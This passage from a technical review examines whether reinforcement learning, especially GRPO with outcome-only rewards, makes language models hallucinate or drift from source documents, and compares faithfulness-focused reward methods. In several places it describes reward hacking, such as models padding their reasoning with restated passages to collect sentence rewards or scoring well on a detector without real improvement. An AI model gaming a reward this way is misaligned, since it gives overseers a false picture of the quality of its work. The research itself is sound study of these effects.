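| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 and 9.0 | 68.1 and 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 and 1.8 | 45.4 and 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 and 5.9 | 54.5 and 34.4 |
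| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 and 5.9 | 64.1 and 58.5 |
| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version | 7.2 and 3.9 | 63.2 and 47.2 |
| Distillation | Llama-3.3-70B and its R1-distilled version | 21.9 and 16.9 | 74.1 and 75.2 |

All four models trained with a cold start followed by reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on both tests. Two of the three models trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on both, and the third, DeepMath-Zero, gained slightly on SimpleQA but lost 20 points on TriviaQA. All five distilled models averaged between 0.4 and 9.6 points lower than their counterparts across the two tests.

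Yao and colleagues' comparisons are too loosely controlled to support their conclusion that the full sequence of training reduces hallucination and either part alone increases it. V3 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, and R1's final training included general factual questions. For Qwen3-32B, another of the four successful models, they compared one set of weights with thinking on and off, which doesn't test training. They paired GLM-4-9B, an ordinary finished model, with a reasoning model that wasn't built from it. Only the GLM-4-32B comparison sets a base model against its reasoning version. The gains there were small (0.6 and 2.7 points), and the company that made the model could also have taught it more facts during fine-tuning.

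Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, because an invented answer, an "I don't know" and an endless loop all count as incorrect. When DeepMath-Zero was asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, it kept repeating variations of one made-up line and never gave an answer. Someone who saw only its final output would have seen no false claim.

Yao and colleagues checked the incorrect answers for such repetition and for mismatches between the chain of thought and the final answer. In a typical mismatch, a distilled model concluded in its chain of thought that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, then answered "Fred Hager". On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's incorrect answers involved repetition and 4.3% involved a mismatch, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

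These faults can explain only part of DeepMath-Zero's 20-point decline. The model got 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and the two faults affected at most 19% of those, or about 12.5% of all questions. Even if it would otherwise have answered all of these correctly, more than 7 points of the decline would remain. There are no such figures for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, whose decline was larger.

Reinforcement learning probably changed how the models retrieve facts and present answers, rather than erasing the facts. On average, it changed DeepMath-Zero's parameters by only about a fortieth of the difference between Qwen3-14B and its base model.

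*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) shows that answer format can have a large effect on such tests. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions without documents. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. When they instead extracted the answer from each response and checked whether it contained the reference, the share rose by only 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore in how the model phrased its answers. This affects Yao and colleagues' results less because they used a judge model that ignores phrasing, but a judge still can't mark a response correct if the answer never appears in it.

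The remaining 9.9 points are a real improvement in recall. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can evidently help a model recall facts if the training questions ask for facts. The declines Yao and colleagues found may come from training only on mathematics and similar problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Training also affected how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for GLM-4-Z1-32B than for its base model (0.120 against 0.146), but larger for DeepMath-Zero than for its base (0.156 against 0.114).

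Recall matters for summaries mainly because it affects whether an unsupported addition is true. For example, a model that adds the year of the London mayoral election might correctly write "2016" or, if its recall is faulty, "2015". A model with poor recall might also add less, because it has fewer details to draw on. R1 is consistent with this, since it recalls facts better than V3 and adds more unsupported material to its summaries.

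### The figures for o1 and o3

The common claim that reasoning models hallucinate more owes much to a table that OpenAI published in April 2025. PersonQA is the company's own set of questions about people, which the models answer without documents. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports these results, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
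|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, but accuracy also rose. OpenAI attributes both increases to o3 making more claims overall. If both rates are percentages of all questions, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. The share of answers that were wrong was then 25% for o1 (16 of 63) and 36% for o3 (33 of 92). The error rate per answer therefore rose by a factor of about 1.4, and the rest of the increase in hallucinations came from o3 answering more often.

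Shi and colleagues cite the system card as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones, but all three models in the table are reasoning models, so the table can't support that comparison. It shows a difference between two generations, and OpenAI did not disclose everything that changed between them. OpenAI found that the effect was minor on SimpleQA. Willison knew of no further published details about PersonQA and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

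The pattern still resembles what Shi and colleagues observed, because o3 seems to have become much less likely to leave a question unanswered. However, the 33% figure does not measure how often o3 adds unsupported material to a summary.

### Reading a passage after training on mathematics

The closest study to the missing experiment is *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one through GRPO with a reward for correct answers and the other by imitating a larger model's correct solutions. Because both versions started from the same weights and were then trained only on these problems, the comparison is much cleaner than those between finished models.

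Two of the tests require the model to use or check a text. In CoQA, it answers a series of questions about a passage, and in HaluEval, it judges whether a given text contains a hallucination. IFEval tests whether the model follows simple instructions.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
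| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all four scores, while imitation raised the mathematics score but lowered the scores on the three general tests. A second imitation run, on solutions written without a long chain of thought, did almost as badly on the general tests.

The model's scores rose on tests of reading passages and spotting hallucinations, but they are too low to measure those abilities. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgment, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is almost certainly not answering in a form that the scoring program recognizes. A score of 10% on CoQA is just as implausible for a model that could already solve 60% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. Some or all of the CoQA gain from 10.0 to 28.2 may have come from learning to give short, clear answers, which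 mathematics training rewards.

Huan and colleagues also examined over 20 published reasoning models and found the same general pattern. Reinforcement learning usually preserved or improved performance on tasks that need little reasoning, while fine-tuning on reasoning text usually harmed it. The exception among the models trained with reinforcement learning was DAPO-Qwen-32B, which got slightly worse overall and whose recall also declined in Yao and colleagues' tests. In both studies, distillation tended to do harm, but the results for reinforcement learning alone differed, perhaps because the studies tested different abilities.

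Huan and colleagues had models trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation write a resignation email, then compared each word with the original model's predictions. The chosen word's ranking had changed in only 14 places for the model trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 158 for the one trained by imitation. Many of the 158 were signs of needless deliberation, such as "wait" and "alternatively". If this holds for summaries, reinforcement learning on mathematics should leave most of a summary's wording unchanged.

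That doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a single changed word can add an unsupported claim, as "cannabis" did in R1's summary about the grow house. Yin and colleagues also found larger changes when they measured the model's internal responses. After training on GSM8K, its response to mathematics problems stayed close to the original, but its response to requests for tools shifted considerably.

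The missing experiment could be run without new training, because Huan and colleagues have released their models and the versions of Tulu 3 from before and after RLVR are public. Researchers could have each pair summarize the same few hundred articles, then ask annotators to mark unsupported additions and classify them as benign or harmful.

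## Rewarding only the final answer in document-based question answering

Training on questions about supplied documents directly rewards careful reading, unlike training on mathematics problems. Nie and colleagues trained small reasoning models on such document questions and compared the models' answers with the passages both before and after training.

Nie and colleagues used GRPO on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The prompt told the model to use only the knowledge provided and to put its answer in a box. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, each with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and a simple rule rewarded the correct ones. They then tested the models on five datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA (this time with its passages), NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA.

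### How an unsupported step earns credit

One question asks which film has the director who was born earlier, *Wild City* or *Codine*. According to the passages, Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and was born in 1955, while Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and was born in 1921. The answer is therefore *Codine*. Suppose that a model writes four responses:

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
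| Colpi was born in 1921 and Lam in 1955. | *Codine* | 1 | +1 |
| Colpi was born in 1921 and Lam in 1965. | *Codine* | 1 | +1 |
| Lam directed *Codine* and Colpi directed *Wild City*. | *Wild City* | 0 | −1 |
| Colpi was born in 1921 and Lam in 1915. | *Wild City* | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so a correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and an incorrect one has −1. Nie and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, but GRPO's scaling produces the same advantages.

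Outcome-only rewards penalize a misreading only when it changes the answer. Training reinforces the year 1965, which contradicts the passage, just as much as the correct year in the first response. It discourages 1915, which is equally unfaithful, because that year led to the wrong film.

### Answers before and after training

Nie and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge whether the passage supported each final answer. They also calculated F1, which here measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

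| Model | Faithful answers, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% and 81.8% | 69.3 and 69.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% and 80.0% | 60.2 and 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% and 77.3% | 44.9 and 38.7 |

The largest of the three models became clearly less faithful, although its F1 hardly changed. The model distilled from R1 became much more faithful, but its answers matched the reference answers less closely. The change for Qwen3-0.6B is small enough that it could be due to chance.

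These figures come from the revised version of the paper. An earlier version has the same scores before training but different ones afterwards:

| After GRPO | Faithful answers, earlier and revised | F1, earlier and revised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% and 81.8% | 69.2 and 69.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 79.4% and 80.0% | 38.6 and 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 74.8% and 77.3% | 38.9 and 38.7 |

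(For Qwen3-1.7B, the earlier version prints an average F1 of 71.2, but its five scores average 69.2.)

Faithfulness moves in the same direction in both versions, but Qwen3-1.7B's decline is 2 points in one and more than 8 in the other, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Qwen3-0.6B's F1 falls by 22 points in one version and rises by 3.5 in the other. The revised version reports averages over repeated runs, which for the distilled model typically varied by only about a point. The 25-point difference in F1 is therefore unlikely to be random variation, and the training or scoring probably changed between versions.

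The judge is also lenient about additions. Its prompt includes sample answers to a question about which of two magazines started first. The sample passage dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844 but gives no date for *First for Women*. One answer presented as fully supported still says that *First for Women* "was launched much later". That is true but is not in the passage, so this example encourages the judge to accept benign additions.

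The answers are mostly names or short phrases, so the model has little room to add material. The faithfulness score therefore mainly measures whether the answer agrees with the passage. It can't measure whether training makes a model add material the way R1 did in its summaries.

### Why one model improved and another got worse

The distilled model had the most room to improve. On NewsQA, it gave faithful answers 67% of the time before training, compared with 87% for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled in the same way. Rewarding correct answers strongly pushes a model that reads poorly to use the passage. Qwen3-1.7B already gave faithful answers nine times out of ten, so it had little room to improve and more room to get worse.

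The distilled model's falling F1 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because F1 penalizes wordy answers. If the reference answer is "Arthur's Magazine", the 15-word sample answer in the judge's prompt contains both correct words and 13 others. Its precision is 2/15 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.24, even though the judge should accept it. Longer answers could therefore lower F1 while the share of faithful answers rises. The model may also have given more answers that agree with the passage but don't answer the question.

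For Qwen3-1.7B, F1 stayed the same while faithfulness fell. Reference answers come from the passages, so an answer that matches one should normally count as faithful. Faithfulness therefore probably fell mostly among answers that already had a low F1. Before training, the model may have given answers that the passages supported but that didn't address the question, and after training it may have guessed or given no answer.

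The limit of 2,048 tokens per response may have contributed to the decline in faithfulness. During GRPO training, responses averaged 1,805 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, 1,514 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1,027 for the distilled model. Qwen3-1.7B's average is so close to the limit that many of its responses were probably cut off, and a response cut off before the answer can't give a supported one. Qwen3-1.7B also lost the most faithfulness, while the distilled model, which had the shortest responses, gained. This fits the explanation, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. If truncation was the cause, a higher limit might remove much of the decline.

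The models' earlier training could matter too. All three had learned to reason by imitating larger models, but from different examples. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a model's reasoning influences its answer and whether a verifier can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Outcome rewards did not reliably produce either property, but both improved during reinforcement learning when supervised training on a small set of high-quality reasoning came first. These properties differ from faithfulness to a source, but the result shows that the effects of the same kind of reward can depend on what the model learned beforehand.

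Very small models are also sensitive to the form of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions with a search tool. Three rewards were compared at the same point in training, and the one given only for exact matches produced the fewest exact matches in every run. Rewards that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers worked better. The all-or-nothing reward that Nie and colleagues used might therefore have effects of its own in models this small.

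### Support for the reasoning text

Nie and colleagues also tracked how faithful the distilled model's chain of thought was on NewsQA during training. Many sentences in a chain of thought have little to do with the answer, so they removed steps to find the ones that mattered most, then counted how often the passage supported all of these key sentences. Before training, it did so for 39% of the distilled model's responses and 53% of Qwen3-1.7B's.

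As GRPO training continued, the distilled model's final answers became more faithful, but its key reasoning became less so. Nie and colleagues conclude that the reward reinforced unsupported steps whenever the answer was correct, as in the example with the wrong birth year.

Their other measurements complicate this explanation. Before training, 21% of the sentences in the distilled model's reasoning were unsupported when its answer was correct, compared with 41% when it was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 8% and 20%. GRPO compares only responses to the same question, so a reward for correct answers should discourage unsupported sentences if, for any one question, they are more common in the wrong responses. But they may be just as common in the correct ones, and the overall difference may arise because hard questions lead to both more mistakes and more unsupported sentences.

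Longer reasoning could also explain part of the decline. A response fails if a single key sentence is unsupported, so longer reasoning would score worse even with the same error rate per sentence.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, avoided this problem by measuring the average share of supported steps. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO on questions about supplied texts, some from Wikipedia and some from logic exams. The reward depended on the answer and on a basic format. Two judge models assessed the reasoning steps:

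| Model | Supported steps by the Qwen judge, before and after | Supported steps by the Gemma judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7% and 63.6% | 68.2% and 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% and 77.7% | 74.3% and 75.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3% and 76.1% | 78.4% and 77.5% |

The judges agreed that the smallest model's reasoning became somewhat less faithful. The larger models' faithfulness changed by about 2 points at most, in different directions. All three models gave better answers after training. Outcome-only rewards can evidently make a model's reasoning less faithful, but the effect seems modest and doesn't occur in every model.

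One of Pham and colleagues' examples shows that an unsupported reasoning step can be harmless. The question asks for the main airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. The passages name his club, IF Brommapojkarna, but only hint at its location. A Qwen model stated from memory that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. An outcome-only reward would reinforce that unsupported step.

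In the human-labeled part of *GRACE*, 49.5% of the chains of thought with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which judge models disagreed, so this is not a general rate.

### New questions based on unsupported steps

Nie and colleagues argue that an unsupported step matters even when the final answer is correct, because the same misreading could produce a wrong answer to another question. In the example with the two films, a model that misreads Lam's birth year as 1965 would still pick *Codine* but would get Lam's age wrong if asked.

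To test this, the researchers collected NewsQA responses that had a correct answer but an unsupported sentence in the reasoning. They gave GPT-5.2 the passage, the original question and the reasoning with the unsupported sentence marked, and had it write five new questions answerable from the passage. The model under test tried each question five times, and they kept the one it got wrong most often. The distilled model failed on 59% of the resulting questions and Qwen3-1.7B on 49%.

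These rates exaggerate the danger. The prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to write highly adversarial questions, with an extra distraction and at least two details to untangle, so they would have been hard even for a model that had read the passage correctly. Choosing the worst of five questions also raises the failure rate. If a model had a 30% chance of error on every attempt, its worst question out of five would show an average error rate of about 54% by chance alone. Questions written in the same way from fully supported reasoning would have provided a baseline.

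The trained models then faced the same questions:

| Faithful answers to the new questions | Distilled model | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| After GRPO | 52.9% | 62.2% |
| After the method that Nie and colleagues propose | 69.3% | 69.4% |

Nie and colleagues present this as evidence that outcome-only rewards have severe consequences, but the two models improved by about 12 and 10 points after GRPO. Part of that gain is probably artificial, because the researchers selected questions that the models got wrong before training, and almost any change to a model would raise its score on such questions. Even so, the test provides no evidence that GRPO made the models more vulnerable to these questions.

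### Checking each sentence during training

Nie and colleagues address this by rewarding the reasoning sentence by sentence. They call their method FaithRL, as Gui and colleagues call a different method. HHEM compares each sentence of the chain of thought with the passage. If the final answer is wrong, every part of the response receives −1. If it is correct, the answer receives +1, each supported sentence +1 and each unsupported sentence −1. In the earlier example, the response that put Lam's birth in 1965 would still receive +1 for its answer, but −1 for the sentence with the wrong year.

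The method also lets the model retry after a mistake. When HHEM flags a sentence, the training program removes it and everything after it, keeps the supported sentences before it, and has the model continue from there. Training uses both versions of the response. Suppose the original continuation led to a wrong answer (−1) and the new one to a correct answer (+1). The shared opening receives both rewards, which average zero, while training discourages the faulty continuation and encourages its replacement.

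If every supported sentence earns a reward, a model can collect rewards by repeating the passage. In one response to the question about *Wild City* and *Codine*, the distilled model repeatedly restated who had directed which film and remarked that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them. To discourage such padding, the program penalizes any sentence that is nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one, and the penalty grows each time the reasoning returns to the same point.

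The revised version reports these averages for the distilled model:

| Training | Faithful answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Imitating its own correct responses | 69.7% | 47.3 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 73.1% | 51.9 |
| GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

FaithRL's lead over GRPO is small in faithfulness but very large in F1. It also reduced the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning, from 21% to 6% in responses with correct answers and from 41% to 11% in those with wrong ones. Qwen3-32B judged these sentences, so the improvement isn't just a result of learning to score well on HHEM. For the Qwen models, the gains over the untrained models were smaller. In the earlier version, the share of faithful answers rose from 81.3% to 84.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 90.1% to 92.0% for Qwen3-1.7B.

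Much of the benefit may come from shorter responses rather than from checking whether statements are supported. The distilled model's responses averaged 337 tokens during training with FaithRL, about a third of their length with GRPO. The earlier version of the method limited length directly by penalizing responses with too many sentences or overly long ones. Without the penalty for long sentences, the distilled model's F1 fell from 56.8 to 32.7, lower than with plain GRPO. Without either penalty, outputs became so long that training collapsed. Adding only the length penalties to plain GRPO would show how much the sentence-level rewards contribute.

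The two versions also differ on how much resampling helps. Without it, the distilled model's share of faithful answers was 78.6% in the earlier version but 67.2% in the revised one. The revised version's figure is far below plain GRPO and barely above the untrained model.

A sentence-level reward can make a model less faithful if the detector behind it is unsuitable. When Nie and colleagues used Qwen3-8B instead of HHEM to check the sentences, Qwen3-1.7B's share of faithful answers fell by almost 9 points during training, to 81.3%. HHEM worked much better here, even though it misses many subtle errors in summaries.

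### A larger model that cites its evidence

The tests with short answers do not show what happens when a model writes a longer text from its sources. Chen and colleagues' medical system comes closer to that case. It searches medical literature, writes a summary of the evidence in which each claim should cite a retrieved document, and then answers the question. The system uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is several times larger than the models Nie and colleagues trained.

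Chen and colleagues first taught the model to do this by having it imitate examples they had filtered for correct answers and supported claims. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps and rewarded one version only for the correct answer.

| Measure | After imitation | After outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| Claims without a supporting citation | 16.5% | 31.8% |
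| Match with the evidence physicians listed (F1) | 65.1 | 58.7 |

The share of claims without a supporting citation almost doubled while accuracy rose. These figures are averages over three training runs. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a 14-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and its verdicts agreed well with physicians' verdicts (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

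Like the chain of thought in the other experiments, the evidence summary comes before the answer and is not scored during training. But clinicians are supposed to read and rely on the summary, so its errors are harder to dismiss than unsupported sentences in hidden reasoning.

The 31.8% measures more than unfaithfulness, because it includes claims with no citation even if one of the retrieved documents supports them. The model had learned to cite by imitation, and the outcome-only reward did not reinforce citing, so part of the increase could be missing citations rather than invented evidence. The model also chose its own searches, so it may have had different documents after training.

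Still, the model seems to have relied heavily on memory. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text, the outcome-only version's accuracy fell by only 5 points. How much a model can answer from memory may also explain why the distilled model in Nie and colleagues' experiment became more faithful. A model with 1.5 billion parameters remembers few of the facts that link one Wikipedia article to another, so it usually has to read the passages to earn a reward. A 7-billion-parameter model can answer many medical exam questions from memory, so rewarding only the answer gives it little incentive to use the documents it cites.

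## Rewarding support from the source

Outcome-only rewards make some models less faithful. The cause could be reinforcement learning itself, or only a reward that ignores the source. Several research groups have kept the algorithm but changed the reward so that the model is also rewarded for answers its documents support. If that makes the model more faithful, reinforcement learning itself isn't the problem. But the reward usually comes from a detector of unsupported claims, and a model may learn to score well on the detector without becoming more useful or more careful.

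### From search results to reasoning to answer

Search-R1 learned through outcome-only reinforcement learning to consult Wikipedia while working on a question. It writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results and reasons again, until it is ready to answer. It earns a reward only if the answer exactly matches the reference. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check three links in this chain:

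- Reasoning to search: does the query follow from a need that the reasoning identified?
- Search results to reasoning: does the next piece of reasoning use the results, without ignoring them, contradicting them or making claims they don't support?
- Reasoning to answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the answer?

Only the second link compares the model's text with a source. The other two test whether the model is consistent with itself. The table shows how often each model's reasoning passed the second check, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and how often its answers were correct. ReSearch and DeSA are similar search models, and all four models have 7 billion parameters.

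| Model | NaturalQuestions: correct answers | NaturalQuestions: reasoning passed | HotpotQA: correct answers | HotpotQA: reasoning passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 68.5% | 43.3% | 56.4% |
| Search-R1 with an added format reward | 48.8% | 24.1% | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 70.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 25.5% | 42.4% | 16.0% |

DeSA answers almost as accurately as Search-R1, but its reasoning fails the check far more often. Reasoning can fail without inventing anything, though. For example, the version of Search-R1 with a format reward often went straight from the search results to another query without discussing what it had found. The scores all come from fully trained models, so they can't show whether outcome-only training made the models' reasoning worse.

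Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with extra rewards of 0.05 for the second link and 0.02 for the third, compared with 1 for a correct answer. To detect the second link, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 verdicts from an older Claude model. The detector matched one researcher's hand labels on 91 of 100 examples.

The version with only the second-link reward did best. Over seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. But the detector that supplied the reward also measured the improvement in reasoning, and its scores are not very stable. It gives the unmodified Search-R1 57.5% on HotpotQA in one of the paper's tables and 61.4% in another, a difference almost half as large as the reported gain.

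The timing of the extra reward also mattered. Zhou and colleagues held it back for the first pass through the training data and then phased it in. When they applied it from the start, 76.6% of the reasoning passed, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They regard this as reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the reward. The pass rate might also reflect a real improvement in the reasoning, since accuracy was no lower than that of the original Search-R1. A second detector or a human reader could have told the two apart.

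### Credit for individual steps

Gui and colleagues changed both the reward for the answer and the way GRPO distributes it. They used questions about supplied documents. Some of the documents lack a fact needed for the answer, and in those cases the right response is to decline.

Their reward depends on how good the model was to begin with. If the untrained model is right on a share x of the questions and gives a wrong answer on a share y, a correct response earns y, a wrong answer costs x, and declining an answerable question earns nothing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at about 59.2% and 16.3% on one of the test sets. With those values, a model that has a chance p of answering an answerable question correctly would earn on average

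0.163p − 0.592(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 78%. Below that, the model does better to decline than to guess.

The second change applies to the reasoning, where Llama-3.3-70B checks each sentence against the facts needed for the answer. Training then reinforces only the supported sentences in responses with a positive advantage, and discourages only the unsupported sentences in responses with a negative advantage. A model that states Henri Colpi's birth year correctly but then picks the wrong film is no longer penalized for the birth year.

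While Gui and colleagues trained the Qwen model, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. The share did not improve meaningfully with GRPO or with TruthRL, a method that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. But the check is narrower than faithfulness because a sentence that accurately reports an irrelevant passage fails it, so part of the rise may come from leaving out digressions. The detector, Llama-3.3-70B, also supplied the step-level signal during training, and Gui and colleagues don't report using a second detector.

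The final answers are harder to game because the judge compares them with known answers. The following averages over three test sets come from the detailed results for the Qwen model:

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 18.7% | 32.0% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 87.5% |
| TruthRL | 73.3% | 9.7% | 17.1% | 91.1% |
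| Gui and colleagues' method | 70.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 94.1% |

Gui and colleagues report 82.4% correct responses over all questions, against 82.8% for GRPO. The overall figure counts a justified refusal as correct, so it barely changed even though the model lost 7.6 points on answerable questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the model declined 37% of the questions it could have answered from the documents. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the loss on answerable questions was 3.2 points.

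Most of the improvement also came from the answer reward, which doesn't depend on the source. That change alone cut the share of all questions answered wrongly from GRPO's 14.4% to 8.8%, and adding the step checks brought it to 7.3%. Penalizing mistakes evidently helped more than checking the reasoning. Even plain GRPO left the model no worse at declining unanswerable questions, presumably because the training data included some, as in the mathematics experiments by Shi and colleagues.

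FSPO, an earlier step-level method, goes further in separating the steps from the outcome. Li and Ng (2025) used HHEM in *The Hallucination Dilemma* to compare each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages. A supported sentence scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1, and the average is added to the reward for the answer. FSPO also reverses the advantage when a sentence's score and the outcome disagree, so training discourages a contradicted sentence in a successful response and encourages a supported sentence in a failed one. Gui and colleagues' method would only avoid penalizing the supported sentence.

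Li and Ng also offer a theory of why outcome-only rewards cause hallucination. If a model is right with probability p, the standard deviation of a simple form of the training signal is √((1 − p)/p) times its mean. At p = 1%, the signal is usually zero and its standard deviation is about ten times its mean, so learning is erratic. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. These arguments explain why a model might stay wrong on hard questions, but not why it would start adding unsupported material to a summary of a document it was given.

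The results have the same limitation, since TruthfulQA measures factuality, not faithfulness. After training with FSPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base answered 58.4% of its questions truthfully, up from 38.2%, and the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. The training data included 8,000 mathematics problems, which probably account for much of the gain in mathematics. Li and Ng compare FSPO with GRPO on the same data only in graphs, where FSPO does better in mathematics and at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones.

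Gui and colleagues reran FSPO on their own task with mixed results. The Llama model gave fewer wrong answers than with GRPO (11.8% against 16.1%), but also fewer correct responses (73.0% against 80.7%). The Qwen model did worse than GRPO on both counts, and slightly worse than with no training. FSPO's benefits don't seem to carry over reliably, though a competitor's rerun may not show a method at its best.

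### Long answers and summaries

All of these methods train models to give short answers. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, wanted to improve longer texts too, without using a detector as the reward. Their method, Dual-GRPO, has the model write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The short answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference. To score the long answer, the program replaces the source with it and gives the model the question again. If the model still finds the correct short answer, the long answer earns 1. Correct formatting earns another 1.

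The 10,000 training questions came from Wikidata facts, which GPT-4o turned into short passages. In some passages, Si and colleagues replaced the true fact with a false one, so that a model relying on its memory would lose the reward.

The result was tested with MiniCheck, a detector that had not been used in training. A response counted as faithful only if MiniCheck found that the source supported every statement.

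| Model, before and after training | News summaries | Simplified Wikipedia text | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.2% and 74.4% | 77.1% and 84.4% | 58.5% and 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.4% and 72.4% | 57.8% and 86.1% | 61.2% and 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 68.2% and 75.7% | 82.3% and 91.1% | 63.4% and 68.4% |

Every score rose, as did accuracy on short questions. GPT-4o rated the longer texts as better written, and Si and colleagues cite a human evaluation as further support. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning with a simple automatic check can make summaries more faithful, although a version of MiniCheck was only slightly better than chance on the hard cases in *FaithBench*.

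Si and colleagues also trained the Llama model with plain GRPO on the same questions, rewarding only the short answer. When asked for summaries, the trained model copied fragments of the source and no longer wrote complete sentences. GPT-4o gave its longer texts an average quality score of 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model. Si and colleagues left out its faithfulness score because the copying had made that score meaningless. Outcome-only training spoiled these summaries by leaving too little of the model's own writing in them, whereas R1's summaries had too much.

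The reward for long answers can also fail to penalize details that the source doesn't support. When asked which country Super Mario comes from, a model earns the same for "Super Mario originated from Japan" and "Super Mario, the famous plumber, originated from Japan", even if the source never mentions plumbing. One of the showcase answers may contain such an addition. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the Qwen model replied before training that the passages didn't answer the question. After training, it cited a television episode in which a character shouts "Opa!", then explained that the word often expresses joy or approval, which sounds like background knowledge.

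*MaxIM* (2026) describes the general problem for models that keep a running summary during a long task. If the reward depends only on how well a summary predicts a later result, many different summaries get the same reward, including some with invented text. To address this, *MaxIM* adds a term that favors summaries that depend strongly on their source text.

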